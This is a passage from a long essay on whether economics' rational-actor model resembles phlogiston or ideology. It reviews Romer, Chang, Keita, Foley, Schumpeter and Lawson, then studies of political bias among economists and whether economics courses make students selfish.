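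In 1982 Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott introduced the real business cycle model, which explains recessions by falls in A. If output drops by 2 per cent and inputs by half a per cent, A has dropped by 1.5 per cent, and the model treats that drop as the cause of the recession. Romer objects that nobody has found events in particular firms or industries that would account for such falls, or explained what such events would be. He repeats a story from an economist who asked Prescott at a student's examination what these shocks were. Prescott is supposed to have growled, "They're that traffic out there," in a room overlooking a congested bridge.

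Romer thinks monetary policy plainly caused at least two recessions. After Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1979, the inflation-adjusted interest rate that banks charge one another rose from about zero to about 5 per cent. Two recessions followed, and in the second, unemployment climbed from 7.2 to 10.8 per cent. Officials had expected higher interest rates to slow the economy. Yet in a well-known model that Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters fitted to a period including those years, monetary policy accounted for only a small part of the changes in output and inflation. Most of the changes were put down to shocks that nobody observes directly, which Romer renames after trolls, gremlins and the aether.

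He argues that such models can deliver almost any result because of the identification problem. Suppose we have figures for wages and hours worked over several years. Each year's figures mark the point where the supply of labour met the demand for it, and both curves may have shifted between years. Many different supply and demand curves would fit the same points. To choose among them, an economist has to assume something more, such as that people work the same hours whatever the wage. A different assumption gives different curves, and the figures provide no reason to prefer one over the other.

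The problem grows quickly with the size of the model. By Romer's count, a system of seven variables that may all affect one another has 49 unknown numbers and only seven equations to find them from, so economists must get the other 42 elsewhere. If people's expectations also matter, economists must get 91 elsewhere. He complains that they often hide these choices in technical assumptions that few readers will notice.

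None of this is an argument against the claim that people choose rationally. Romer even uses that claim to explain why he speaks out when other economists keep quiet. He assumes that they all have roughly the same preferences and information, and says he has less to lose by criticising powerful colleagues because he has left academic life. Stigler and Becker favour this kind of explanation, which attributes differences in behaviour to people's circumstances rather than their preferences.

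The macroeconomist Narayana Kocherlakota brings the criticism closer to rational choice in *Thoughts on "The Trouble with Macroeconomics"* (2016). He largely accepts Romer's view of the methods, and lists several essential assumptions that have little basis in evidence. One is rational expectations, roughly the assumption that people make the best forecasts they can with the information they have and don't make systematic mistakes. Kocherlakota wants economists to study how people actually form expectations. He is less convinced by Romer's claim that macroeconomists stuck with bad models out of deference to Prescott and two other leaders, Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent. He blames a taste for general-purpose models that give precise answers to many questions, and points out that other fields of economics have already moved towards evidence.

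### How far the analogy holds

An unobserved cause should be judged by whether different ways of measuring it agree. Utility curves and productivity shocks are unobserved, as phlogiston was, but that can't be what was wrong with phlogiston. Lavoisier explained the heat of a fire by "caloric", a fluid that nobody could see or isolate either, and listed it among the elements. Kim (2008), in *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston*, argues that for French chemists phlogiston was as real as other chemical substances, because they obtained it through laboratory operations. Curved utility functions do badly by the standard of agreement between measurements. Productivity shocks, which Romer calls phlogiston, do better, since he concedes that economists could in principle measure them from output and inputs. The practical difficulty is that if a factory leaves half its machines idle in a recession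 and statisticians count them all as working, productivity will seem to have fallen when it hasn't.

Chang also complicates the charge that phlogiston's defenders only made repairs. He describes a novel prediction that proved correct, although Friedman and colleagues write that the theory survived without "any novel but correct predictions". In 1783 the English chemist Joseph Priestley believed that inflammable air, which we call hydrogen, was phlogiston. If so, a calx surrounded by the gas should absorb it and turn into metal. When he heated a calx of lead in the gas with a large burning lens, the calx absorbed the gas and turned into lead.

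Lavoisier replied that the hydrogen had combined with oxygen from the calx to make water. Priestley had collected his gas over water and so would not have noticed the extra water. Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury and found that Lavoisier was right. He then adopted Henry Cavendish's revised theory, in which hydrogen was water with added phlogiston and oxygen was water without its phlogiston. In 1976 Alan Musgrave applied Lakatos's standards and judged that phlogiston theory made no progress after this.

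Chang answers that Lavoisier's theory did no better. Lavoisier had expected burning hydrogen to produce an acid, and explained the water only after Cavendish had found it. He also predicted that chemists would one day extract oxygen from hydrochloric acid, which contains none. Blumenthal and Ladyman find numerous inconsistencies in Cavendish's theory, where Chang finds none, and consider parts of Stahl's system untestable. But several later versions of phlogiston theory made claims specific enough to be proved false. Antoine Baumé, for instance, held that metals gain weight by absorbing fire, which passes through glass. A sealed vessel should therefore get heavier as the metal inside it turns to calx, but Lavoisier reported that it doesn't.

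This also weakens Lavoisier's complaint that phlogiston was a Proteus. Chang points out that disagreement among phlogiston's defenders is no argument against any one of them. The same is true of economists who propose different utility functions. The complaint applies only to an economist who draws a new utility curve for every task.

The main lesson Friedman and colleagues draw from phlogiston is that economists will keep expected utility until they have something better, as chemists did with phlogiston. Lavoisier thought that explaining burning just as naturally without phlogiston would be enough to shake Stahl's system. By 1796 Priestley could hardly name anyone outside his own circle of friends who still believed in it. Chang shows that the change was slower and patchier, with some chemists combining the two theories and others, such as Humphry Davy, rejecting much of Lavoisier's system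 as well. Still, chemists had a rival theory that explained most of the same things, while economists who study risk have several partial rivals to expected utility and no agreed successor. Romer has a stronger case here, because monetary policy was already a good explanation of the Volcker recessions when modelers attributed them mostly to unseen shocks.

Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, argues that chemists were rational to drop the word "phlogiston" but would also have been rational to keep it, because several prominent chemists had identified phlogiston with hydrogen. Stahl's discovery that metals turning to calx undergo the same process as burning charcoal survived the rejection of his explanation. Similarly, the finding that people buy less of a good when its price rises would survive the rejection of utility theory.

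The historical phlogiston theory guided experiments, got some predictions right and lost support when others failed. As an insult, however, "phlogiston" suggests an empty idea that its believers could stretch to fit any fact. A critic who compares rational choice to the historical theory is saying that rational choice is testable and probably false, and can't also say that no observation could count against it.

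## The argument that the rational-actor model is ideology

Some critics think the rational-actor model has lasted so long for political reasons. They argue that economists keep it because it makes market society look natural or fair, so no number of experiments on how people choose between gambles or trade coffee mugs will persuade economists to give it up.

These critics call the model ideology. Roberts (2024) complains in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation* that people use the word in "too many ways". Many of the critics follow Karl Marx, but *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology* finds three different accounts of ideology in his work. In the first, ideology is a set of ideas that rests on a society's economic arrangements. In the second, it is the ideas of the society's rulers. In the third, it is false consciousness, which is roughly people's mistaken picture of their own situation. Marx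 developed none of these accounts in detail, and they may not be compatible.

### Origin, function and truth

In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), part of which Eagleton reprinted in *Ideology* (1994), the philosopher Raymond Geuss classified the grounds for calling a belief ideological. A critic may object to the belief's origin, to its effects in society, or to the belief itself, either because it is false or because people mistake it for a different kind of belief.

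Suppose an association of landlords pays for a study of rent control. The researcher counts the flats to let in a city before and after the council capped rents, and finds 8 per cent fewer. A critic could call the study ideological in both origin and function, because it exists to serve the landlords' interests and they use it to keep rent caps out of other cities. But whether the number fell by 8 per cent depends only on how many flats were to let before and after the cap. If a tenants' union repeats the count and gets the same figure, the finding is true, even though landlords paid for it and profit from it.

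The study's origin gives us a reason to check it, since landlords might have suppressed a study with the opposite result. A recount can remove that suspicion.

Now suppose the association announces that the study proves rent control is wrong. A count of flats can't prove this, because a council might accept fewer flats in return for letting poor tenants stay where they are, and anyone who disagrees is making a judgement about whose interests matter more. For Geuss, people can misdescribe a belief by mistaking a value judgement for a statement of fact, a social arrangement for a natural one, or one group's interest for everybody's.

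### Keita's argument

Keita (2012), in *Revealed Preference Theory, Rationality, and Neoclassical Economics*, makes all of these accusations at once. He teaches in Nigeria and writes with African students in mind. They learn neoclassical economics as if it were settled science, he says, while the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank apply it to their countries. He defines an ideology as a structured set of beliefs that depends on values but passes for objective fact. His argument runs roughly as follows:

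1. Samuelson tried to rid economics of mental concepts by starting from choices alone, and he failed.
2. Rationality is a norm for how people ought to choose, and describes nobody in particular.
3. The economics of what people do has the same formal structure as welfare economics, which judges how well off they are.
4. So neoclassical economics is really a form of utilitarianism, the ethical theory that we should promote well-being, but economists present it as science.
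5. Economists use it to defend market capitalism.
6. So it is an ideology.

The history of Samuelson's project mostly supports Keita's argument. By 1948 Samuelson was using choices to draw indifference curves, which connect baskets of goods that a buyer ranks equally. Keita adds that choices alone can't show why people make them. Two people may buy the same thing for different reasons, and a student torn between two universities may like each for reasons she can't compare.

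Grüne-Yanoff, though, compared preferences to genes to point out that scientists can use unobserved concepts. Keita replies that genes have empirical content, whereas rationality is like goodness and isn't a natural property of anything. Yet he also cites experiments in which between a quarter and two-thirds of participants violated the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). If experiments can contradict the claim that people's choices satisfy GARP, then that claim has empirical content.

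Keita argues that rationality is a norm by imagining a theorist who defines an ideally good person and then finds that hardly anyone meets the definition. Economists do recommend consistency, and even behavioural economists call departures from it mistakes. But the same standard can be used for both advice and prediction. A bus company uses a timetable to instruct its drivers, and a passenger uses the same timetable to predict when her bus will come, a prediction she can check with a watch. Transitivity becomes nothing more than a norm only if economists treat every violation as a person's mistake and never as evidence against the theory.

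Keita observes that welfare economists, like other economists, work with complete and transitive rankings, but this shared structure proves less than he thinks. A ranking of children by height is also complete and transitive, and it involves no moral judgment. A pair of theorems connects the two branches more closely, but Keita mentions them without their conditions.

### What the welfare theorems prove

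An allocation, meaning a list of who gets what, is Pareto efficient if no other possible allocation would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. According to the first welfare theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient if:

- each person buys the basket she ranks highest among those she can afford;
- nobody is a large enough buyer or seller to influence prices;
- there is a market for everything people care about, so that no factory can dirty its neighbours' washing without paying for it;
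- people know what they are buying and selling;
- preferences satisfy local non-satiation, so a slightly better basket always exists.

The proof resembles the reasoning behind revealed preference. In the simple case, people only trade what they already own. Suppose some other way of sharing out the goods would make Ann better off and nobody worse off. At the equilibrium prices, Ann's new basket must cost more than she had to spend, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new basket must cost at least as much as they had to spend, or they could have afforded something slightly better than what they bought. Together, the new baskets must therefore cost more than everything the group owns, which is impossible because they contain only goods the group owns.

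The second welfare theorem is roughly the converse of the first. A government can reach any Pareto efficient allocation through competitive markets if it first redistributes what people own. This requires further conditions, chiefly that people like a mixture of two equally good baskets at least as much as either one, and that firms have no economies of scale. Keita's summary, that any Pareto efficient state is an equilibrium, leaves out the redistribution.

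Suppose Dora and Eli are the only people in a village with 20 apples and 20 rolls. Both always spend half of what they have on apples and half on rolls, so apples and rolls end up with the same price. The result depends on what each of them owned at the start:

| Dora starts with | Eli starts with | Dora ends with | Eli ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 apples | 18 apples, 20 rolls | 1 apple, 1 roll | 19 apples, 19 rolls |
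| 20 apples | 20 rolls | 10 apples, 10 rolls | 10 apples, 10 rolls |

Both results are Pareto efficient. When Dora ends up with one apple and one roll, nobody can give her more without taking it from Eli. The first welfare theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer that outcome to the equal one. The second welfare theorem implies that a village council that wants equality needn't fix prices or ration bread. It can give Dora 18 of Eli's apples and let them trade.

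Egalitarians can't rely on this too heavily, because the theorem assumes a transfer that doesn't depend on anything people can change. If the council takes apples from whoever grew the most, villagers may grow fewer.

The theorems also don't imply that real markets are efficient. As Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer (2013) stress in *The economic consequences of homo economicus*, economists claim only that markets would reach a competitive equilibrium under carefully specified conditions, not that real markets must. Each condition that fails is a possible reason for a government to step in. In 1956 Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition fails, meeting more of the others may make matters worse. For example, a polluting monopoly keeps its output low to charge a high price. Breaking it up would lower the price but increase pollution, because output would rise.

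Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer also show that the assumption of rationality matters most to the case for markets when economists argue that markets serve people well. Economists can explain an orderly market without it, since Becker's random shoppers produced orderly demand. In Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer's example, a buyer who would pay up to $5,000 for a car gets it for $4,500 from a seller who would have taken $4,000, and each gains $500. But suppose the buyer has misjudged what he wants, and the car is really worth only $3,000 to him. He loses $1,500 while the seller still gains $500, so together they are $1,000 worse off. Economists who follow Friedman and defend the model only as a way to predict prices have therefore given no reason to think that trade makes people better off.

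### Utilitarianism and capitalism

Keita describes rule utilitarianism as the principle that a person should make choices that increase her own welfare, which is closer to egoism. Rule utilitarians usually hold that we should follow the rules that would produce the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. A utilitarian would compare Dora's gain from nine more apples and rolls with Eli's loss, and would probably favour the equal allocation. Someone who relies only on Pareto efficiency cannot choose between the two allocations. Many economists gave up comparing one person's gain with another's loss in the 1930s, after Robbins argued that such comparisons had no scientific basis. To the extent that neoclassical economists find nothing wrong with great inequality, as Keita complains, it is partly because they stopped being utilitarians.

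His argument is stronger when he calls the theory "preference utilitarianism". Welfare economists usually count people as better off when they get what they prefer, which is an ethical claim that no experiment on choice could establish. An economist who presents it as a finding makes the mistake Geuss described of treating a value judgement as a fact.

The remaining claim is that the model serves as a defence of capitalism. In *On the Problematic State of Economic 'Science'*, Keita (2014) attributes the turn from political economy to "economic science" partly to a wish to avoid the political implications of Marx and the classical economists. The dates don't fit a simple version of this story, because Jevons presented an outline of his theory in 1862, five years before Marx published the first volume of *Capital*. Economists may still have welcomed the theory later because it drew attention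 away from class.

Keita is more convincing when he says that people use neoclassical economics to argue for privatisation and against public spending. But the landlords used the count of flats in the same way, and that didn't make the count wrong. His argument is a good reason to watch for values that economists pass off as facts. It does not show that economists' claims about how people choose are false or untestable.

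### Markets that look like nature

Marx's objection applies to markets as well as to theories about them. As Hausman summarises it, people create markets through their attitudes and actions, and markets then dominate them. When steel becomes cheaper abroad and a town loses its mill, the residents may see the closure as a natural disaster, like a flood. Marx thought that markets really did dominate people, but that this only seemed natural, because people could organise production differently.

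*Rationality and Ideology in Economics* (Foley, 2003) extends the objection to rational choice. Foley places economists in the tradition of Thomas Hobbes and John Locke, who began with individuals competing for scarce things and argued that they would agree to set up property and government. He calls this half the story at best, because it leaves out how market society turns people into calculating individuals who see one another as rivals. In his view, economists flatter people by calling them rational and persuade them that they would have freely chosen a society much like the one they have.

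The missing half is a causal claim that researchers can investigate. Henrich and colleagues' results from 15 small-scale societies give it mixed support. How people made a living was related to how they bargained, but those who traded more made higher offers.

Foley also thinks that rationality gives economists their authority. He says they recognise one another by their willingness to start from rational individuals, and that the leading journals reject papers that don't. He doubts that failed predictions will ever change this. He calls the refutation of rational choice one of the few robust results in the human sciences, but he also suggests that rationality "puts no real limits on theories". These statements apply to different versions of rationality. Experiments have refuted the general rule that people maximise their payoffs, but the claim that people maximise utility, with no restriction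 on what they value, fits any behaviour. That includes behaviour under socialism, so the claim can't by itself favour capitalism.

### How an empty claim can have political effects

The Cambridge economist Joan Robinson thought utility was both empty and political. In *Economic Philosophy* (1962) she wrote of its "impregnable circularity", because utility is supposed to explain why people buy goods, but we infer that goods have utility from the fact that people buy them. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer report that she also objected to adding up different people's utility, since a unit that exists only in one person's mind is not a unit. The charge of circularity, like Sen's complaint about preferences, fails once an economist uses a buyer's ranking to predict what else the buyer will purchase.

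Robinson thought the whole purpose of utility had been to justify leaving markets alone. But she saw that it could also be an argument for progressive taxes and the welfare state, if an extra dollar does more for a poor woman than for a rich one.

An empty claim can serve that purpose if its meaning changes partway through an argument:

- A man took out a payday loan, so he preferred to have it.
- He preferred to have it, so he is better off with it.

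The first line is true by definition if "preferred" only means "chose", but the second is a claim about his welfare and may be false. Anyone who doesn't notice the change in meaning will think economics has proved that every voluntary purchase is good for the buyer. I think this is the most convincing reason to call some uses of the model ideological, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### How the discipline keeps its dominance

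Arnsperger and Varoufakis are more interested in why economics departments tolerate so little dissent than in capitalism. Part of their explanation is that a graduate student who questions the basic assumptions will struggle to publish, and that well-meaning colleagues will advise her to leave such questions until she retires.

Arnsperger and Varoufakis explain economists' silence about their basic assumptions without accusing them of bad faith. They draw on the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster, who held that we can explain a practice by its benefits to a group only if the group's members neither intend the benefits nor recognise that the practice produces them, and if the benefits help to keep the practice going. Arnsperger and Varoufakis argue that the silence meets these conditions. In their account, because economists rarely discuss the assumptions, outsiders see an impressive technical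 science and pay for more of it. The money goes to economists who build models, which gives them even less reason to discuss the assumptions. Most of them sincerely believe that their methods are the best available.

Arnsperger and Varoufakis appeal mainly to what anyone who has worked in an economics department will have noticed as evidence of this feedback. They also admit that they haven't explained why governments and private donors are so generous. The same process could also protect a true theory. A medical student who rejected germ theory would find it hard to get funding too, but we wouldn't conclude that the theory was ideology.

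Some sustainability researchers argue more broadly that mining, finance and other powerful industries use neoclassical economics to justify their hold over governments, and that this harms the climate and the poor. Some of the doctrines they attack, such as the idea that a government must balance its budget like a household, don't follow from rational choice, and many neoclassical economists reject them. Neoclassical economists usually recommend taxing pollution, a policy that polluting industries have seldom welcomed.

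### Schumpeter on vision and rules

In his December 1948 presidential address to the American Economic Association, published as *Science and ideology* (1949), Joseph Schumpeter agreed with the critics that economists can't escape ideology. He argued that every inquiry starts from a "vision", a picture of how things fit together that researchers form before doing any analysis, and that their hopes and social position shape it. *Schumpeter on Ideology*, in the magazine First Things, quotes his remark that most economists, like Marx, find ideology "only in others and never in themselves". He didn't think they were lying, because he saw ideologies as truthful reports of what people think they see.

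But Schumpeter thought that researchers could correct a vision by following rules of procedure, which *Schumpeter and the Idea of Social Science* (1997) describes as essentially rules of observation and logic. Schumpeter writes that the rules "tend to crush out ideologically conditioned error", in a passage that Heller quotes in *Schumpeter on economics & sociology as sciences*. He didn't want economists to give up their visions, because without them nobody would have anything new to investigate.

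Experiments on the ultimatum game worked much as Schumpeter hoped. Economists who had expected responders to accept a cent found that they refused dollars, and many changed their models. His remedy works less well if the rules are part of the problem. If, as Foley says, journals require every paper to start from optimising individuals, careful observation will not correct that starting point.

### Mathematics as a rival explanation

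In *Mathematical Modelling and Ideology in the Economics Academy* (2012), the Cambridge economist Tony Lawson argues that economists are united above all by their attachment to mathematical models, and that critics are wrong to think something else unites them. These models work only if the people in them respond to the same conditions in the same way every time, as someone who always picks the top of a fixed ranking does. Economists would therefore have reason to assume rationality even if they had no interest in defending capitalism. Lawson accepts that economists are ideological in a broad sense when they believe that serious economics must be mathematical, because this is a background idea they rarely question, but he denies that they hold it to protect the powerful.

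The two explanations make different predictions. If economists mainly wanted to defend markets, they should welcome a good defence in plain words and resist a mathematical model that shows markets failing. Their treatment of Mises and his followers suggests the opposite. Few economists have defended markets more strongly than this group, but its members mostly avoided mathematics and have little influence in leading departments. George Akerlof won a Nobel prize partly for a 1970 paper on used cars. He showed that if buyers can't tell good cars from bad, they will offer only an average price, owners of good cars will withdraw them, and the market may collapse although everyone in it is rational.

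This favours Lawson's explanation of what economists publish, but the political explanation may still be partly true. Equations can make a value judgement hard for outsiders to spot, and officials may find an economist's advice more useful for that reason.

### Socialists with the same models

In 1920 Mises argued that socialist planners could not work out the cheapest way to produce anything, because without markets for land and machines they would have no meaningful prices. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange used neoclassical theory to answer him. In Lange's scheme, the state owns the factories and a planning board sets prices, raising them when goods run short and lowering them when goods pile up. The board tells managers to use the cheapest methods and to expand output until one more unit would cost as much as its price. Under the right conditions, the result is as efficient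 as a competitive market. Abba Lerner developed similar ideas.

In this debate the socialist relied on equilibrium theory, and the defenders of capitalism attacked it. Friedrich Hayek, for example, replied that no board could gather the knowledge scattered among millions of people. Foley notes that Lange's result suggests both that socialism could be as efficient as capitalism and that capitalism already does what an ideal socialist planner would do. Foley suspects that the second reading has had more ideological force.

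In the 1980s, the analytical Marxist John Roemer built models in which people own different amounts of property and each does the best she can with it. People with little property choose to work for those with a lot, who choose to hire them. Roemer thus derived classes of exploiters and exploited from rational choices, without assuming that capitalists cheat or use force. Arnsperger and Varoufakis count analytical Marxism among the approaches that share the neoclassical assumptions.

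These cases show that the rational-actor model does not imply a defence of capitalism, but not that it is politically neutral in practice. If economists used the model almost entirely to defend markets, that pattern would need explaining even though the model has other uses. Critics can reasonably ask how often economists use it to defend markets and how often to criticise them, and a handful of socialist examples is not enough to answer that.

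### Whether the charge is testable

Critics who say that no observation could count against rational choice should also say what would be evidence against their own claim that it is ideology. That evidence will differ depending on which accusation they are making.

Historians can test claims about the model's origins with letters, dates and records of who paid for research. Claims about its function are harder to test, but they do have observable consequences. If the model helps to reconcile people to inequality, students who learn it should become more accepting of inequality than similar students who don't. If it survives because it serves the wealthy, economists who use it to argue for higher taxes on wealth should find it harder to fund or publish their work than equally skilled colleagues who reach the opposite conclusion. Researchers have also tried to measure whether economists' politics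 affect their results. We can test the claim that economists present values as facts by checking whether they state the conditions of the welfare theorems in their writing and give a reason for equating preference with well-being.

The charge that the model is ideology becomes untestable when a critic treats every reply as further proof. If economists deny any political motive, the critic concludes that the ideology runs deep. If socialists use the model, the critic concludes that even its opponents have absorbed the ideology. If economists add fairness and mistakes to their models, the critic concludes that they are doing so to preserve it. Popper similarly accused Marx's followers of reinterpreting contrary evidence to fit their theory.

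Foley comes close to this when he says that no accumulation of anomalies will dispel the power of rational-actor theory. We could treat that as a prediction that would fail if economists dropped the theory because of the evidence. Many have already dropped parts of it, such as the assumptions that people care only about their own money and that they judge probabilities correctly. But Foley regards theories of limited rationality as extensions of the old programme that still have lower standing in the profession. To make his prediction testable, he would have to say how much economists must change, and how much standing the new theories must gain, before he would count it as wrong.

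## Evidence on whether economics is ideologically biased

Researchers have tested several claims about ideology in economics that are narrower than Foley's:

| Claim | What we should see if it is true | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Politics affects which ideas economists accept | They judge the same statement differently under different authors' names, and their policy views line up by party | Names make no difference, and disagreements follow no political pattern |
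| Politics affects what economists find | Left- and right-leaning researchers get different answers to the same question | Results have no relation to researchers' politics |
| Economics courses make students selfish or conservative | Students change more during a course than similar students who don't take it | The students already differed before the course |
| Economic ideas change behaviour outside universities | Judges or traders who learn a theory start to act on it | They act as they did before |

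Much of this research is about economists' opinions on policy. Two economists can disagree about the minimum wage while using the same model of rational choice, so a study can find political bias in the profession without finding a flaw in the model.

### The same statement under different names

Javdani and Chang (2023), in *Who said or what said?*, asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to rate their agreement with 15 statements from 1 to 5. Most of the statements came from prominent mainstream economists. Some participants saw no authors' names. The rest saw each statement randomly attributed to either a mainstream writer or someone further from the mainstream, such as the Marxist economist Richard Wolff.

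Attributing a statement to a less mainstream name lowered average agreement by 0.26 points, from about 3.6. This is 22 per cent of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the spread of opinion. Agreement fell for 12 of the 15 statements. It fell most, by about half a standard deviation, for a statement criticising mainstream economics and its methods. Yet 82 per cent of the participants had said that people should reject a claim only on its substance.

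Someone who can't check a claim about trade may sensibly give more weight to an author with a good record. Javdani and Chang reply that if economists were doing this, the authors' names should have affected them all equally. Instead, a less mainstream name reduced agreement by 5 per cent of a standard deviation among economists on the far left and by 36 per cent among those on the far right. The less mainstream authors were mostly to the left of the others.

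This is good evidence that politics affects whom economists trust, but weaker evidence that their trust is unreasonable. An economist who has concluded from years of research that markets usually work well will expect authors who deny it to be wrong more often. Javdani and Chang also call it a sign of bias that economists on the right agreed less with the statements even when they were attributed to mainstream authors. That doesn't follow, because those economists may have thought the statements were false.

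The participants who saw no names agreed least, averaging 0.41 points below those who saw mainstream names. Even a less mainstream name therefore seems to have increased agreement on average. Javdani and Chang attribute this to a general deference to authority. But the participants who saw no names had also read a notice saying that the names were left out so that they would judge only the content, which may have made them more critical.

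Men reacted more strongly than women to a less mainstream name, with an effect of 24 per cent of a standard deviation for men and 14 per cent for women. *Engendering Pluralism in Economics*, a working paper, reports a related pattern in economists' opinions. It finds that support for some progressive positions falls more steeply from the political left to the right among men than among women.

Only the statement about economists' methods comes close to addressing the rational-actor model. The reaction to it suggests that critics from outside the mainstream get a less favourable hearing, as Arnsperger and Varoufakis would expect, but a single statement is weak evidence.

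### Agreement and political alignment

*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) examined the answers that 41 economists from seven leading American departments gave to 80 policy questions. Only 6 per cent of the answers opposed the majority view. Disagreement was rarer on questions that economists had studied extensively. Gordon and Dahl also checked whether some economists consistently gave free-market answers while others consistently worried about market failure or inequality, and found no more consistency of this kind than chance would produce.

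Van Gunten, Martin and Teplitskiy (2016), in *Consensus, Polarization, and Alignment in the Economics Profession*, studied the same panel after it had grown to 51 members and been asked almost 200 questions, and did find a political pattern. Economists who thought school vouchers would improve education also tended to oppose a higher minimum wage and to doubt the value of the 2009 stimulus. One scale, from support for free markets to support for intervention, accounted for 10 to 12 per cent of the variation in answers. No scale accounted for as much in any of 1,000 random reshufflings of the data.

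Both results can be right. Suppose 20 economists answer ten questions, and two of them dissent on each. Agreement is 90 per cent whoever the dissenters are. The disagreement looks like chance if the dissenters change from question to question, but if the same two always take the free-market side, they have a shared outlook, even though the profession still agrees on most things.

How much economists agree also depends on the questions. The panel's organisers included some easy ones, such as whether people who refuse vaccines impose costs on others. Van Gunten (2023), in *Mapping economists' belief spaces using survey data*, later found a similar mix of fairly high agreement and political alignment in a representative survey of American economists. *Divided we stand* (2023) argues that economists who sign political petitions are split much as American politics is, but signers probably have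 stronger political views than other economists.

Van Gunten and colleagues found that members' positions on the scale were related to where they worked and to their ties with political parties, but not to where they had trained. This suggests that departments hire like-minded people more than they convert their students. All the members belonged to the mainstream, which shares a commitment to models of rational individuals. Economists can evidently share this commitment and still take different sides in politics.

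### Politics and published results

Economists' opinions in a survey matter less if research methods keep politics out of their results. Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2024), in *Political Language in Economics*, tested this by training a computer program to predict economists' politics from their academic articles. They classified some economists as left- or right-leaning by their campaign donations and the petitions they had signed, then looked for phrases that one side used more. "Child care" and "post-Keynesian" were more common on the left, and "public choice" and "rent seeking" on the right. When given one economist from each side whose politics it had not been trained on, the program correctly identified which was which about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

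People with different politics may just study different subjects, so Jelveh and colleagues adjusted for the topic of each article. They then collected published estimates of quantities that matter for policy, including the effects of minimum wages and job training. The estimates economists reported tended to match the political lean of their language, favouring government intervention on the left and leaving markets alone on the right.

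Their main example is the top rate of income tax. According to a standard formula, the rate that raises the most revenue is:

t = 1 / (1 + a × e)

Here e is the percentage by which rich people's reported income rises when the share they keep after tax rises by 1 per cent. The number a depends on how top incomes are distributed, and is about 1.5 in the United States. The best rate is 1/1.3, or 77 per cent, if e is 0.2, and about 60 per cent if e is 0.44. Jelveh and colleagues found that going from the estimate with the most left-wing authorship to the one with the most right-wing authorship lowered the recommended rate from 77 to 60 per cent.

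That is a large difference for a government setting taxes. But economists on both sides can put their estimates into the same formula, whose usual derivation assumes that people weigh what they would keep against the effort of earning it. Their politics is related to their estimates of e, not to whether they assume rational choice.

The link could also exist without politics having changed anyone's results. The blog post *Me on Economists' Ideological Divide* suggests that economists may choose their politics to fit their understanding of the economy. For example, a researcher who keeps finding that minimum wages destroy jobs has a reason to move to the right.

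### One data set, 71 teams

Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, used an earlier experiment that asked researchers about their politics before they saw any results. The 158 researchers, in 71 teams, said whether they wanted immigration laws tougher or looser. The teams then all used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Their 1,253 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

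Borjas and Breznau report that research teams in favour of immigration were more likely to find that it raised support for social programmes. After adjustments for the teams' size, skills and disciplines, the estimate from a team against immigration would typically fall at the 16th percentile, and the estimate from a team in favour at the 63rd. Five choices in the analysis accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. For example, some teams measured immigration by the share of residents born abroad, and others by the number of people arriving each year.

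Before the adjustments, the average estimates were almost the same, at 0.014 for teams in favour and −0.019 for teams against. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced the larger difference partly to how Borjas and Breznau had classified disciplines. Adjusting for a category that contains only one team removes that team's results from the comparison between political views. Four teams were each the only one in their category, and their 80 estimates went against the hypothesis. When Auspurg and Brüderl brought these estimates back in, the effect was no longer statistically significant.

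Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that they made a coding error and stand by their conclusions. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, the critics tried 84 versions of the analysis and found a significant effect only in the original and two similar versions. A reader commenting on the post pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration because they hope it will weaken support for the welfare state, so it isn't clear which result a supporter of immigration would want.

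The critics seem to have the better case. The effect depends on how the analyst classifies four teams, which makes it weak evidence, particularly since only nine teams opposed immigration. Even a robust result would have shown little about economists, because more than four-fifths of the researchers were sociologists or political scientists. The research question also did not involve rational choice.

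### Whether economics courses make people selfish

In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had students play the prisoner's dilemma for money. Economics students defected 60 per cent of the time and other students 39 per cent. When players could promise to cooperate and had time to make their promises credible, the gap almost disappeared. In a separate survey of professors, about 9 per cent of the economists gave nothing to charity, a larger share than in any other discipline surveyed.

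None of this shows that economics made anyone selfish, because selfish people may be more likely to choose it. Frank and his colleagues tried to deal with this by asking students at the beginning and end of a term whether, for instance, they would return a lost envelope containing $100. Students of an economist who specialised in game theory became more cynical than students in an astronomy class. Students of another economist, who studied economic development in China, changed less.

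Anthony Yezer and two colleagues tested students' behaviour by leaving stamped envelopes containing $10 in economics classrooms and in others. Students returned 56 per cent of the envelopes from the economics classes and 31 per cent of those from the other classes. The sample was small, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that economics students are generally less honest than others.

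Newer studies follow the same students over time. Suppose economics students give away 30 per cent of a sum of money in September and 28 per cent in December, while other students give 40 and then 39 per cent. The gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 11, so the course could explain at most one point of it. A researcher who looked only in December might attribute all 11 points to the course.

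Bruno Frey and Stephan Meier had unusually good data on whether studying economics makes people less generous, because students at the University of Zurich chose every semester whether to pay small sums into two funds for fellow students. Frey and Meier found that those who gave less, mainly business students, had done so from the start, and that studying economics did not lower their contributions. Yoram Bauman and Elaina Rose studied donations at the University of Washington and found that economics majors gave less because less generous students chose the subject, but that students in other subjects gave less after taking an economics course.

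In a 2021 study, Daniele Girardi and colleagues applied the method from the September and December example to four intermediate microeconomics courses with different content. They measured students' generosity in experiments and asked about their policy views and how selfish they thought other people were. None of the courses had a detectable effect on students' selfishness or on their beliefs about other people's, and the effects on policy views were small. This is evidence against the idea that learning the model makes students more accepting of inequality, though a single term may be too short to show a slow change.

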